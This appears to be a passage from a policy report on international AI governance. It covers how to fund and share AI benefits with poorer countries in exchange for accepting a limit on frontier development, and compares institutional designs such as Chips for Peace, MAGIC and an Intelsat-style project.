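A levy of 1% on the $100 billion that Todd reports would raise $1 billion a year, or about $1.40 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. Finding the recipients and sending them the money could easily cost more than the payment.

A payment of $100 a year would add roughly a tenth to the income of someone who lives on $3 a day, and more where local prices are low. Such payments would cost $70 billion a year in total. If AI companies contributed 1% of their revenue, they would need $7 trillion in revenue to fund the payments, 70 times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned in July. If they contributed 5%, they would need $1.4 trillion. Under the Windfall Clause, one signatory with yearly profits of about $1.5 trillion could fund the payments alone.

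AI revenue is growing fast enough that some of these figures are conceivable within a decade. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares estimates of what companies must earn to justify their spending on AI. By 2030 they would need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year, five to six times their current AI revenue. A 1% levy on that would provide $34 to $43 a year for each person in extreme poverty. But Bernstein and Cummings think AI is a bubble, so they present these revenues as a threshold the industry may not reach.

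Smaller amounts can still pay for services. The clinic scheme discussed earlier cost 17 cents per inhabitant, so $1 billion would cover a similar service for everyone in extreme poverty more than eight times, if costs elsewhere were the same. The same sum could instead give a million people $1,000 each. At the present level of AI income, a fund would do more good by paying for a few cheap services or giving larger grants to fewer people than by sending everyone an equal share.

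### What a limit does to the money

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, define a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". A strict development limit is meant to prevent many of those breakthroughs, so a frontier state under such a limit could promise poorer countries half of all profits above $12 trillion without expecting to pay anything.

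Existing models would keep earning money, but profits could still collapse. AI companies have ordered computing power on the assumption that they will keep growing. Anthropic alone has commitments worth $895.4 billion, according to Rijo. If a limit stopped that growth and suppliers still insisted on payment, a developer with healthy sales could report losses for years.

The table compares four schemes. The last column is for a scenario in which a limit halves Nvidia's profits and chip sales, while people use existing models as much as before. The fixed contribution of $10 billion is arbitrary and equals less than 0.01% of world output.

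| Scheme | Raised a year at present | Per person in extreme poverty | Raised after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, signed by Nvidia | $1.4 billion | $2.00 | $0.1 billion |
| 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales | $4.3 billion | $6.10 | $2.2 billion |
| 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $1.0 billion | $1.40 | $1.0 billion |
| Fixed contributions by states | $10 billion | $14.30 | $10 billion |

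Payments under the Windfall Clause would fall the most because of its threshold. Halving Nvidia's profit would bring it close to $120 billion, so the payment would fall by more than nine-tenths. Revenue from a levy on chip sales would fall in proportion to sales, and could nearly vanish if the agreement capped chip production. Revenue from a charge on hours of use would fall less, since existing chips would keep running.

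With fixed contributions, the donor states bear the risk. A health ministry would know its income in advance and could hire staff. But governments often fail to pay what they have promised, as their record on aid shows, and recipients would gain nothing extra if AI made the donors much richer. Donors could deposit several years' contributions when the agreement starts, so that a new government could not stop the payments at once. The treaty could also add a share of AI revenue on top of the fixed minimum, so that recipients would receive more if that revenue grew.

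A Windfall Clause could still be worth signing for the period after a limit ends. While the limit lasted, extreme profits would be further off and less likely, so promising to share them would cost a company less in expectation, and its board would agree more easily than during a race. But a government that needs money for its clinics now should give such a promise little weight.

### Paying governments or individuals

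A global fund also needs a rule for dividing its money. Dennis and colleagues ask whether shares should be equal per country or per person. If $10 billion were split equally among about 130 developing countries, each would receive $77 million, or about $7,700 per person in Tuvalu and 5 cents per person in India. Equal shares per person would remove this disparity but send about a fifth of the money to China, which is itself a frontier state. Dividing the fund in proportion to the number of people in extreme poverty in each country would direct it better, but would rely on surveys that are old or unreliable in some of the poorest countries.

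Payments to governments can fund things that individuals cannot buy, such as a power line or a public health service. But officials may steal the money, spend it on their supporters, or cut their own health budget by the amount they receive. A fund could release the money in instalments after outside audits, or pay contractors and clinics directly. Auditors can detect theft more easily than they can determine what a government would have spent without the grant.

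Direct payments to individuals bypass the recipient country's treasury. GiveDirectly, a charity, already sends cash to poor households, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, has backed the Windfall Trust, a project to work on distributing AI's gains. But recipients need identification and a way to receive money, and a government can block a scheme that bypasses it. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière, which had made huge profits from Congolese uranium, offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a large sum for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

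Giving people cash is not always the best use of the money either. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found several health programmes, including malaria prevention, more cost-effective than cash grants. They sketch a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund in which experts in fields such as public health and economics would choose the most effective projects. To prevent corruption, more than one manager would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve one that mainly benefited their own country. The fund could also limit how much any one country received.

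These rules mostly guard against dishonest managers. The limit per country would also reduce what a corrupt government could steal, but it would hurt large countries with many poor people unless the fund set it in proportion to population. If a government misused its grant, the fund could send the remaining money through local clinics or directly to households, so that people did not lose support because of their government's conduct.

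## Offering benefits in exchange for restraint

Frontier states could give access, chips or money to every country unconditionally, but if they want other governments to accept a limit on frontier development, they will probably make restraint a condition. The benefits then have to outweigh what a country could gain by refusing.

### When a government would join

A government that compares its two options will join if

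qB + R > D − E

B is the value of the promised benefit, and q is the chance that it arrives. R is the reduction in risk that depends on the country joining. D is what the country expects to gain by developing AI outside the agreement, and E is the penalty it expects for doing so. D − E is its outside option, or what it expects to get by staying out. All the amounts are the government's estimates, in any common unit.

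Suppose D is 10, E is 3 and R is 2. Staying out is worth 7, and the added safety offsets 2 of that, so qB must exceed 5. A government that fully trusts the promise will join for a benefit worth slightly more than 5. If it thinks the promise has an even chance of being kept, B must exceed 10.

R covers only the safety that the country's own signature produces. If the other members will keep to the limit anyway, the country benefits from their restraint without signing, so R is zero. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes this free-riding as a general problem with AI safety, since everyone gains from a lower risk of disaster whether or not they helped to reduce it. For a free rider with the same outside option, qB must exceed 7, so at even odds B must exceed 14.

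| Government (D = 10, E = 3) | q | R | B must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to safety by joining, fully trusts the promise | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Adds to safety by joining, gives the promise even odds | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Free-rides, gives the promise even odds | 0.5 | 0 | 14 |
| Free-rides, mostly trusts the promise | 0.9 | 0 | 7.8 |

For the free rider, raising trust from 50% to 90% cuts the required benefit almost by half. Penalties also have a large effect when trust is low. At 50% trust, each extra unit of penalty (E) reduces the required benefit by two units.

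Real countries differ more than these examples. If the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up within months. If only the United States and China stopped, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developers would probably catch up in a couple of years. For either country, R is therefore close to the whole value of the limit, and a government that took the danger seriously might join without being offered any benefit. A small country with no AI developers has an R near zero, but its D is also near zero, so a modest benefit would be enough. The countries that would need the largest benefits are those that have enough chips and engineers to become frontier developers and expect others to keep the world safe in the meantime.

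R also depends on how likely a government thinks an AI disaster is. A government that considers one very unlikely will put R at zero, however powerful its companies are. Convincing that government of the danger might cost much less than paying it for restraint.

### Conditional and universal sharing

A benefit gives a government a reason to accept limits on frontier development only if its country would lose the benefit by staying out of the agreement. Benefits shared with every country can reduce poverty, but they don't make joining more attractive than staying out, because a country receives them either way.

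Blomquist and colleagues distinguish public goods, such as a stable climate, from club goods, such as satellite networks. An extra user of a club good takes little or nothing from the others, but its owner can exclude outsiders, which nobody can do with a public good. Hosted access to a model is close to a club good, although each user takes up some chip capacity. Frontier states can also withhold money and hardware, but they cannot restrict model weights, research or software fixes to members once these are public.

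Free substitutes also reduce the value of a conditional offer. Suppose frontier states offer the first government a benefit of 12, and it sees a 50% chance of receiving it. The expected value is 6, so it joins. Then a company releases an open-weight model that does part of the same job and is worth 4 to the country whether it joins or not. Joining now adds only 8 if the benefit arrives and nothing if it does not. The expected gain falls to 4, and the government stays out unless the offer rises above 14. An outsider might also use the open model as a starting point for its own development, which would raise D.

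A coalition that offers access to AI in exchange for restraint has a reason to discourage free models and cheap commercial services, even safe ones, because they make its offer less attractive. Dennis and colleagues point out that most of the world can already use downloadable models near the frontier. Restricting these models to strengthen the offer would hurt people in many countries that were never going to break the limit on frontier development. Conditional sharing also excludes people whose government refuses to join, even if they are poor and have little say in the decision.

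A two-tier scheme can avoid part of this conflict. Every country would receive basic tools for health and education, but only members would receive large chip shipments, the newest models and most of the money. The basic tier would have no effect on the decision to join, so the coalition would have to pay for it on humanitarian grounds.

A country's place in the upper tier must also depend on what its government does. The American AI Diffusion Rule, now largely repealed, put close allies in a group with almost no restrictions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Under such a rule, a country that cannot become a close ally gains nothing by restraining its AI developers unless doing so moves it to a better group.

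### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the best-known proposal for tying benefits to restraint. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a coalition with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from developing high-risk systems.

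These commitments depend on each other. Benefits compensate members for accepting regulation, and export controls stop a country from avoiding regulation by leaving. A central organisation would set standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors and national intelligence services would look for violations, and members would review each other's compliance. A country that broke the rules could face expulsion and lose its supply of frontier hardware and software. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, described earlier, relies on a similar threat.

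O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the scheme from the start and to choose among subsidised models, help adapting them, computing power for inference, training and cash. Letting them choose would make each dollar more useful, because a country with no use for a data centre could take money instead. The proposal would not cap development. It would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, and some dangerous ones could be sold with safeguards. The same coalition could enforce a cap, but its members would then give up more and could reasonably ask for more in return.

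A country might join, collect its benefits and leave. O'Keefe warns that poorly designed sharing could let a defector keep chips and model weights. Suppose the government that was offered 12 at even odds, before any free substitute appeared, receives 5 of the 12 in the first year as chips it can keep. The remaining 7 then has an expected value of 3.5. Adding R of 2 gives 5.5, less than the outside option of 7, so the government leaves. The chips may also have raised D. The government might still stay if early delivery made it trust the remaining promises much more, but it is safer to spread the benefits out and keep the largest ones revocable.

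The plan also depends on the coalition controlling the chip supply. Chinese technology already comes with fewer conditions, and O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined. He leaves open whether only democracies should be members. A coalition that excluded China could still regulate its own members, but it could not offer them a worldwide limit on frontier development.

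### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the balance of power. Power sharing includes providing frontier model weights, offensive military technology or a veto over the development of new systems. Money, medical tools and monitored access to models are normally benefit sharing, but the size and permanence of a benefit can change its category. A very large payment that the giver can never take back starts to look like power sharing, because the recipient can use it to become a rival.

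Benefit sharing should be enough to persuade a small state to join. If the state could gain only 2 from independent development, expected a penalty of 1 for pursuing it, and saw a 50% chance that the promise would be kept, it would join for any benefit worth more than 2, even with R at zero. A reliable health service or a few years of grants could be worth that much. The state might still ask for a vote or an appeals process to make the benefits more certain, but it would not need control over frontier models.

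What China would need depends on whether the United States accepts the same limit. If both countries stop at the same level, each gets the other's restraint in return for its own. China would also want proof that American companies had stopped, and a say in decisions about the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides both, through inspections and a veto on the governing council. The veto, which the United States would also hold, is a form of power sharing.

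A bargain in which China stopped while the United States continued would be far harder to reach. Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would be enough. China might fear that the United States would break its promise and keep sole control of a decisive technology. Justen even considers it possible that China would attack American data centres first. D would be enormous in the joining condition. If D were 100 and the other numbers stayed as in the first example, B would have to exceed 190. No plausible aid budget would cover that, and money could not replace lost security. China would need something that constrained American behaviour, such as a say over how the United States used its best systems. But the United States would then give up much of the advantage that made the one-sided deal attractive.

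Between these extremes, Justen suggests security benefits that reduce a rival's fear without giving it the most capable models. A leading state could share missile defences or early-warning systems, or make a verifiable promise not to build certain offensive capabilities. This would reduce the disadvantage of being behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this helps only in part, because the pressure to race comes from the contest between developers, their impatience, and their disregard for harm to others, and sharing the prize mainly weakens the contest.

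Paying countries according to what they give up gives a government that expects compensation for closing an AI programme a reason to start or expand one first. At even odds, each unit it adds to D raises its price by two units. A coalition could avoid this by basing payments on population and poverty, or on the size of each country's AI industry at a date before negotiations began.

### Sharing technology with a lagging state

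Some benefits increase what a state can gain by leaving the agreement. For example, if a leading state teaches a follower how to build better AI, the follower may become more willing to race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how a follower's position affects the risk of disaster. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and moves up by chance. In every period, each state can wait or use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. More powerful versions are more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

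The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the states. Because e is between 0 and 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

The main comparison is between a race with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, and a race with both at level 2. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is unlikely to succeed, the follower waits until it has caught up. Both states then start using the technology, so the close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the follower's technology works fairly well, the follower takes the risk of using it while still behind. In that case, catching up reduces the danger, because the follower can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

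The model doesn't include sharing, since states learn only by chance. Dennis and colleagues cite it as a warning that sharing could draw a follower into a race, which treats a gift of technology as if it moved the follower up a level. This reading is reasonable for moderate rivals and for weak followers, but for bitter rivals with a capable follower, the same gift would make the race safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence about followers. Falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe development, even though they bore the risk personally. Governments have more time and more advisers than players in a game, so the result is only suggestive.

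Stafford and colleagues get similar results with more than two racers, with disasters that hurt only the state responsible, and without a perfectly safe final level. Other assumptions could matter more, such as that research costs nothing and that a follower can win the race from behind. Stafford and colleagues advise against concluding that outsiders should narrow or widen the gap between great powers. Lowering enmity is a safer aim, because in their model it never increases the lowest achievable risk.

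A verified limit would remove most of the effect of sharing knowledge with a follower while the limit lasted. If inspectors could reliably stop both states from building the dangerous system, the follower could not use what it learned to build it first. But it would keep the knowledge, so the two states could be much closer when the limit ended. A limit on training would also leave both free to rush existing models into weapons. Medicines, money and hosted access to models are therefore safer to offer a moderate rival than lessons in training methods.

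Safety research can raise the overall danger by making states more willing to use a risky technology. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its chance of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower holds back while it is behind. Above 20%, neither state uses the technology while there is a gap between them. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to always use their most powerful version, despite the remaining risk. A limit would prevent this response for any system it prohibited.

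There are also good reasons to share safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that sharing it would signal a wish to avoid a race, and that if one state solved the control problem and shared the solution, other states would probably adopt it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower. It assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's full speed and that the follower's own systems are a separate source of catastrophe. If that is roughly right, the leader protects itself by teaching the follower about safety. Sharing would be much safer under a limit that prevented both from using the research to take new risks.

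### Why cash can fail where technology works

Sharing technology can also give states a reason to keep an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower stops its research and the leader continues. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing. Under the pact, the leader is sure to reach the decisive breakthrough first, and the follower receives useful technology without paying for research. The pact also reduces accidents, because only one state is testing new systems.

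When the stakes are high, the pact may work only if the gap between the leader and the follower is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states accept the pact when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the follower would rather try to win the race. If it is three or more, the leader has too little to fear from a race and stops sharing.

Offering a follower cash to pause its research can fail because the leader's advantage keeps growing. Suppose the leader will stop paying once it is five discoveries ahead, because the follower could no longer catch up. The follower expects this, so it resumes its research at a gap of four, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that in turn and stops paying at three. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two never reach a deal. A single large payment does no better, since the follower can take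 the money and continue its research.

Stafford and Trager find that cash can still work when discoveries come slowly, and that in some cases only cash works. In their model, the leader also keeps developing until it reaches the breakthrough, so the pact resembles a limit on followers alone. If a cap stopped the leader too, the gap between leader and followers would be less likely to grow, and regular payments would be easier to sustain. Cash therefore suits a universal limit better than a one-sided one.

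The pact can hold even when monitoring is poor. A follower that researched in secret would have to hide its discoveries, pay for the work and risk an accident that exposed it, while the leader was already giving it technology for free. For some parameter values in the model, these drawbacks outweigh the gains from cheating. If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share technology on a fixed schedule instead. Large secret projects would still be a danger, and Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect them.

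### Making the promise credible

Followers with a real AI programme can threaten to resume it if the leader stops sharing. Most countries have no such programme, so they need other reasons to believe that the benefits will continue.

A provider that can revoke access can punish violations, but its promise to supply that access is less credible. Justen notes that benefits need more assurance if the giver can easily withdraw them, or if the recipient cannot easily tell whether it has received them. A cash payment is visible and final, whereas access to a model can end suddenly, as it did for foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026. The independent review suggested earlier would still let the provider punish violations but make arbitrary cut-offs less likely.

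Phased steps reduce what either side can lose at once. Suppose a country loses 7 through restraint and receives benefits worth 12. If the parties divide both into ten equal steps, the country risks only 0.7 before it sees whether the next benefits, worth 1.2, arrive. Justen suggests that China could at first halt a programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the deal. This makes China's first step easier, but it leaves the United States facing a rival that could restart quickly. A final step creates another problem, because after it neither side has anything to lose by breaking the deal. The parties can avoid this if the benefits continue for as long as the restraint does.

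Under escrow, a third party holds money that a state loses if it breaks its promise. Suppose frontier states deposit half of a benefit with an institution that is certain to pay it out, while the other half still has a 50% chance of being delivered. The average chance of delivery rises to 75%, so the free rider that needed a benefit of 14 would now accept one slightly above 9.3. Poor countries could hardly afford deposits of their own, but the scheme could hold back part of their benefits as a deposit instead.

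The parties can also agree in advance on penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of chip supplies, but these deter cheating only if someone detects it in time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race at full speed or keep pace with advances in safety. If the safe pace is a fraction g of full speed and cheating stays hidden for a time L, the cheater gains a lasting lead of L × (1 − g). If the safe pace is 40% of full speed, for example, six months of undetected cheating gives a lead equal to 3.6 months of full-speed work.

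In that model, when the risk of disaster is low enough, the threat that the other firm will start racing is not enough to keep the firms restrained. When the risk is high enough, both firms can keep to the safe pace no matter how slow detection is, although they could still end up racing. Between those levels, restraint can depend on how quickly a violation is detected. Inspectors are therefore most useful where governments see a real but moderate danger.

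All of these devices may fail to bind a state that gets far enough ahead. Justen warns that advanced AI could give its owner new weapons, enormous wealth and perhaps immunity from retaliation. Such a state could then forfeit any deposit and ignore any sanction. Suspicion of this alone would be enough to make the bargain fail, because other governments would put q near zero and refuse offers they would otherwise accept.

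A limit that also binds the leader is the best answer to this problem, since it keeps the leader from gaining such an advantage. This protection weakens if better algorithms keep raising capabilities under the limit. Recipients could ask for more of their benefits early, before the leader's position grows too strong. But early delivery gives them less to lose by leaving, so the coalition would have to decide whether it was more worried about the leader breaking its promise to share benefits or recipients breaking their promise of restraint.

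### Leaving the agreement and relaxing the limit

Finke recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

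The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider could use its chips. This is fairly short by historical standards. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, required three months' notice, the Paris Agreement on climate requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. In a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, about 72% had longer notice periods. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

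A notice period protects the other members less when the leaving state already has the chips, because a large cluster could reach the proposed ceiling within hours. Inspectors would have to stay until the last day of the period, and the other members would have to use those months to prepare.

Four months is also too short for a country that depends on the benefits. A health ministry might need a year or more to choose another supplier, test its model in local languages and retrain nurses. The agreement could let a frontier state leave the limit after four months but oblige it to fund existing services for two more years. For the thousand-clinic scheme described earlier, this would cost about $6.8 million, which the state could deposit when it joined. A recipient that left to develop dangerous systems should lose its chips at once, but its clinics could also be funded for two more years.

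If compensation fell as the limit was relaxed, countries without AI developers would have a reason to oppose relaxing it, even after doing so had become safe. Finke expects the members to raise the limit in steps as safety improves. Each step lets countries with developers do more, so they need less compensation. Countries without developers gain little from permission to train larger models, so if their payments also fell, they would lose money just as frontier companies began to earn more. Finke also worries that some parties will spend resources to keep a limit in place for their own benefit.

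Paying recipient countries a share of new AI profits would give them a reason to relax the limit too early. A fixed payment that continued for several years, whether or not the limit changed, would leave them fairly neutral about when to relax it. Frontier states would get no restraint in return for payments made after the limit ended, so they would have to commit to the payments at the start, when they still needed other countries' signatures. Recipients should also ask for access to any more capable models that a higher limit permits. Otherwise they could be left with models at the old limit while the rest of the market used better ones.

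### The objection that conditional sharing is coercion

Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could use benefit sharing to push poorer countries into deals that harm them. A frontier state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for an agreement that mainly protected its own lead. The recipient would then be making concessions to get something it would have had anyway.

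The joining condition does not distinguish such a threat from a real offer. Suppose a country already buys AI services worth 9 to it and could gain 10 from developing its own, for a total of 19. Signing would add 2 in safety. The coalition could offer the country another 9 in benefits, with no penalty for refusing, or threaten to cut off the existing services and impose a penalty of 3 if it refused. Assume the country is certain the coalition would follow through in either case.

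| | Offer of new benefits | Threat to remove existing ones |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying out | 19 | 7 |
| Value of joining | 20 | 11 |
| Result of joining, compared with the present 19 | 1 better | 8 worse |

The country joins in both cases, but the threat gives it a stronger reason to join and is cheaper for the coalition. A coalition that cared only about getting countries to sign would therefore choose the threat. However, the threat leaves the country worse off than before, unless the other members' restraint is worth more than 8 to it.

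Defenders of conditional sharing can reply that every treaty asks for something in return, and that nobody has a right to unlimited supplies of a dangerous technology. This is convincing when the benefit is new, or when what is withheld could be used to break the limit. For example, refusing to sell 100,000 advanced chips to a country that will not accept inspection protects everyone else. But there is almost no such protection in withholding the 32 chips that would run its clinics, or in cutting off the model its nurses already use, and these measures work only by making people suffer for their government's decision.

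Even when an offer is real, a government that cannot pay for basic health care may accept terms that a richer one would reject, so its consent is weaker evidence that the terms are fair. The coalition could reduce this pressure by keeping essential services in the universal tier and attaching only conditions that concern AI risk. This limit on conditions would rule out demanding support in an unrelated United Nations vote or banning the use of another country's safe models.

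The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a presumption against selling chips to countries that don't join, which would affect many that can buy chips today. It also allows economic sanctions against those that keep refusing. The danger of secret training can justify these measures against a country able to build a large cluster, but they are much harder to justify against one that only wants to run existing models and would let inspectors count its chips.

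## Who would own and run the arrangement

Someone has to judge whether a country has kept to the limit on frontier development, and decide what benefits it receives and when they stop. Proposals give these powers to bodies ranging from a single laboratory to a conference of all member states. A country comparing the proposals would want to know who can join, how votes are weighted, who owns the models or the revenue, who enforces the limit and who divides the benefits.

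### A single international developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. No one outside the institution could train a model using more than a set amount of computing, and they suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Member governments would enforce this limit by ordering cloud companies to refuse larger training runs and by checking on each other. They would also deny AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

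The consortium would start with models about as capable as existing ones, try to build provably safe versions, and stop if it failed. Its laboratory might then pause for years, so the consortium could operate under a strict limit. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), calls this arrangement "democratic oversight" and proposes that world leaders and AI experts decide when further development is safe and beneficial.

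Any country could join, and members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results, such as new medicines found by specialised systems. Sharing a finding with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it, though outsiders could also use anything the consortium published. Later, safe general-purpose systems might earn large sums, which the members would have to divide fairly.

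The proposal has no formula for that division and no voting rule, and it does not settle who would own the models. These gaps matter more under a monopoly than in a competitive market. A country that thought its share unfair could still use models from before the ban, but it could not buy a newer one from anyone else.

Secrecy would make the division harder to check. Staff would work in isolated groups under strict non-disclosure agreements, and the consortium would vet its research before showing it even to scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many countries would take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research. A country with no staff inside the consortium would have to rely on the consortium's own account of what it had built and what was too dangerous to share. Poorer members could ask to appoint a few reviewers with full security clearance.

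### A partnership that buys access

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a less ambitious body, the Frontier AI Collaborative. This partnership between governments and companies would bring advanced AI to people the market serves badly. It could build its own systems, but that is so expensive that it might instead pay existing developers for access or for new products. In that case, the developers would presumably keep their models, and the partnership would own little more than its contracts.

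One of its models is Gavi, which promises to buy vaccines that do not yet exist. The Collaborative could, for example, promise to pay for ten million clinic consultations in Hausa by any model that passed a medical test in that language. At the 9.2 cents per consultation estimated earlier, using the model would cost $920,000. Several companies could compete for the contract, and the Collaborative would pay nothing if they all failed.

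This design fits a development limit well, because distributing existing models requires no frontier training. Ho and colleagues are less sure it is a good way to reduce poverty. Many people lack the schooling, connections and local businesses they would need to benefit from AI, and supplying these would be expensive. The same money might do more good in an ordinary development programme.

Ho and colleagues don't specify the partnership's voting rules. If companies had seats on its board, they would help decide how much they were paid, so the rules should bar them from voting on their own contracts. Recipient governments would also need votes, or donors and suppliers could choose products that suited themselves better than they suited the clinics.

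A separate Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. The two bodies could work together, for example by making membership of the Collaborative a reward for accepting the safety rules. The Collaborative might also have to exclude states likely to use the technology for violence. Another precedent that Ho and colleagues mention is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve for countries whose normal supply fails. A similar reserve of licensed models could have kept any foreign clinics that relied on Fable 5 running when the American government blocked it in June 2026.

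### A jointly owned company

Intelsat, an international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites, is a precedent for shared ownership. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how it worked. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technical knowledge. Their companies also got contracts in proportion to the members' investment, if their price and quality were competitive.

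COMSAT, a private company that the American government had set up for the purpose, managed the system. Votes depended on how much each country used it, initially estimated from international telephone traffic, so the United States had a majority. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On some of these questions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it for ever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

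The founders had agreed to renegotiate these rules, and the new ones took effect in 1973. MacAskill later adapted the model for AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The table compares the three versions.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | Proposed AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | About 60%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
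| Basis of votes | Use of the system | Use, plus an assembly with one vote per country | Share of ownership |
| Who runs it | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Check on the United States | Another 12.5% of votes for important decisions | No majority of its own | Two-thirds of votes and of founders for major decisions |

The United States kept poorer countries out of the first Intelsat negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. They still benefited from Intelsat. The telephone company AT&T had planned a network of moving satellites that needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. Intelsat instead used satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which work with simpler ground stations and could cover every continent. It also had to charge all members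 the same price, so when competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices, poor countries paid less too.

The United States accepted this largely because it wanted influence in developing countries during the Cold War. Once that motive faded and rich countries had other suppliers, they stopped supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A sharing scheme that depended on rivalry between the United States and China could end similarly. Equal prices would also help AI users less than they helped telephone users, since few people in the poorest countries could afford the American price.

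MacAskill's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders would together own 15%. Later members, including companies, could buy 23%. The last 10% would belong to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission or attacked a member. These countries would also get cheap, restricted access to models. A country not in good standing would lose all trade related to AI.

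The project would divide half of that 10% equally between countries and half by population. If it paid out a profit of $100 billion, and 185 countries with a combined 7.5 billion people qualified, each country would receive $27 million plus 67 cents per inhabitant. Kenya, with about 57 million people, would get roughly $65 million, or $1.14 per person, which is almost seven times the cost per person of the clinic scheme described earlier.

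However, a poor country could not count on this income. The benefits listed for non-members include profits but no influence over decisions. Profit payouts are not among the major decisions, so the United States could use its ordinary majority to reinvest everything. The two-thirds rule might also be weaker than it looks, because companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the rule counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the second condition, the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which is missing from the draft treaty text attached to the proposal.

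MacAskill calls his choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks nothing broader may be feasible. He expects many of the details to be wrong. His safeguards mostly protect the founders from the United States. For example, half of the data centres would be outside American territory, and every founder could shut them all down, a power that recipients would not have.

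The larger problem for a development limit is that the project is meant to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. It would limit everyone except its own developers. Under a cap that applied to everyone, including the project, a jointly owned company could still buy or license existing models, run them and divide the revenue, but it would earn much less and the United States would have less reason to join.

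### A framework convention with later protocols

States can also begin with a framework convention. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes this as a general treaty that leaves obligations vague, followed by protocols that make them specific. For AI, Villalobos and Maas favour a mixed form, with a wide scope but specific duties from the start wherever states already agree.

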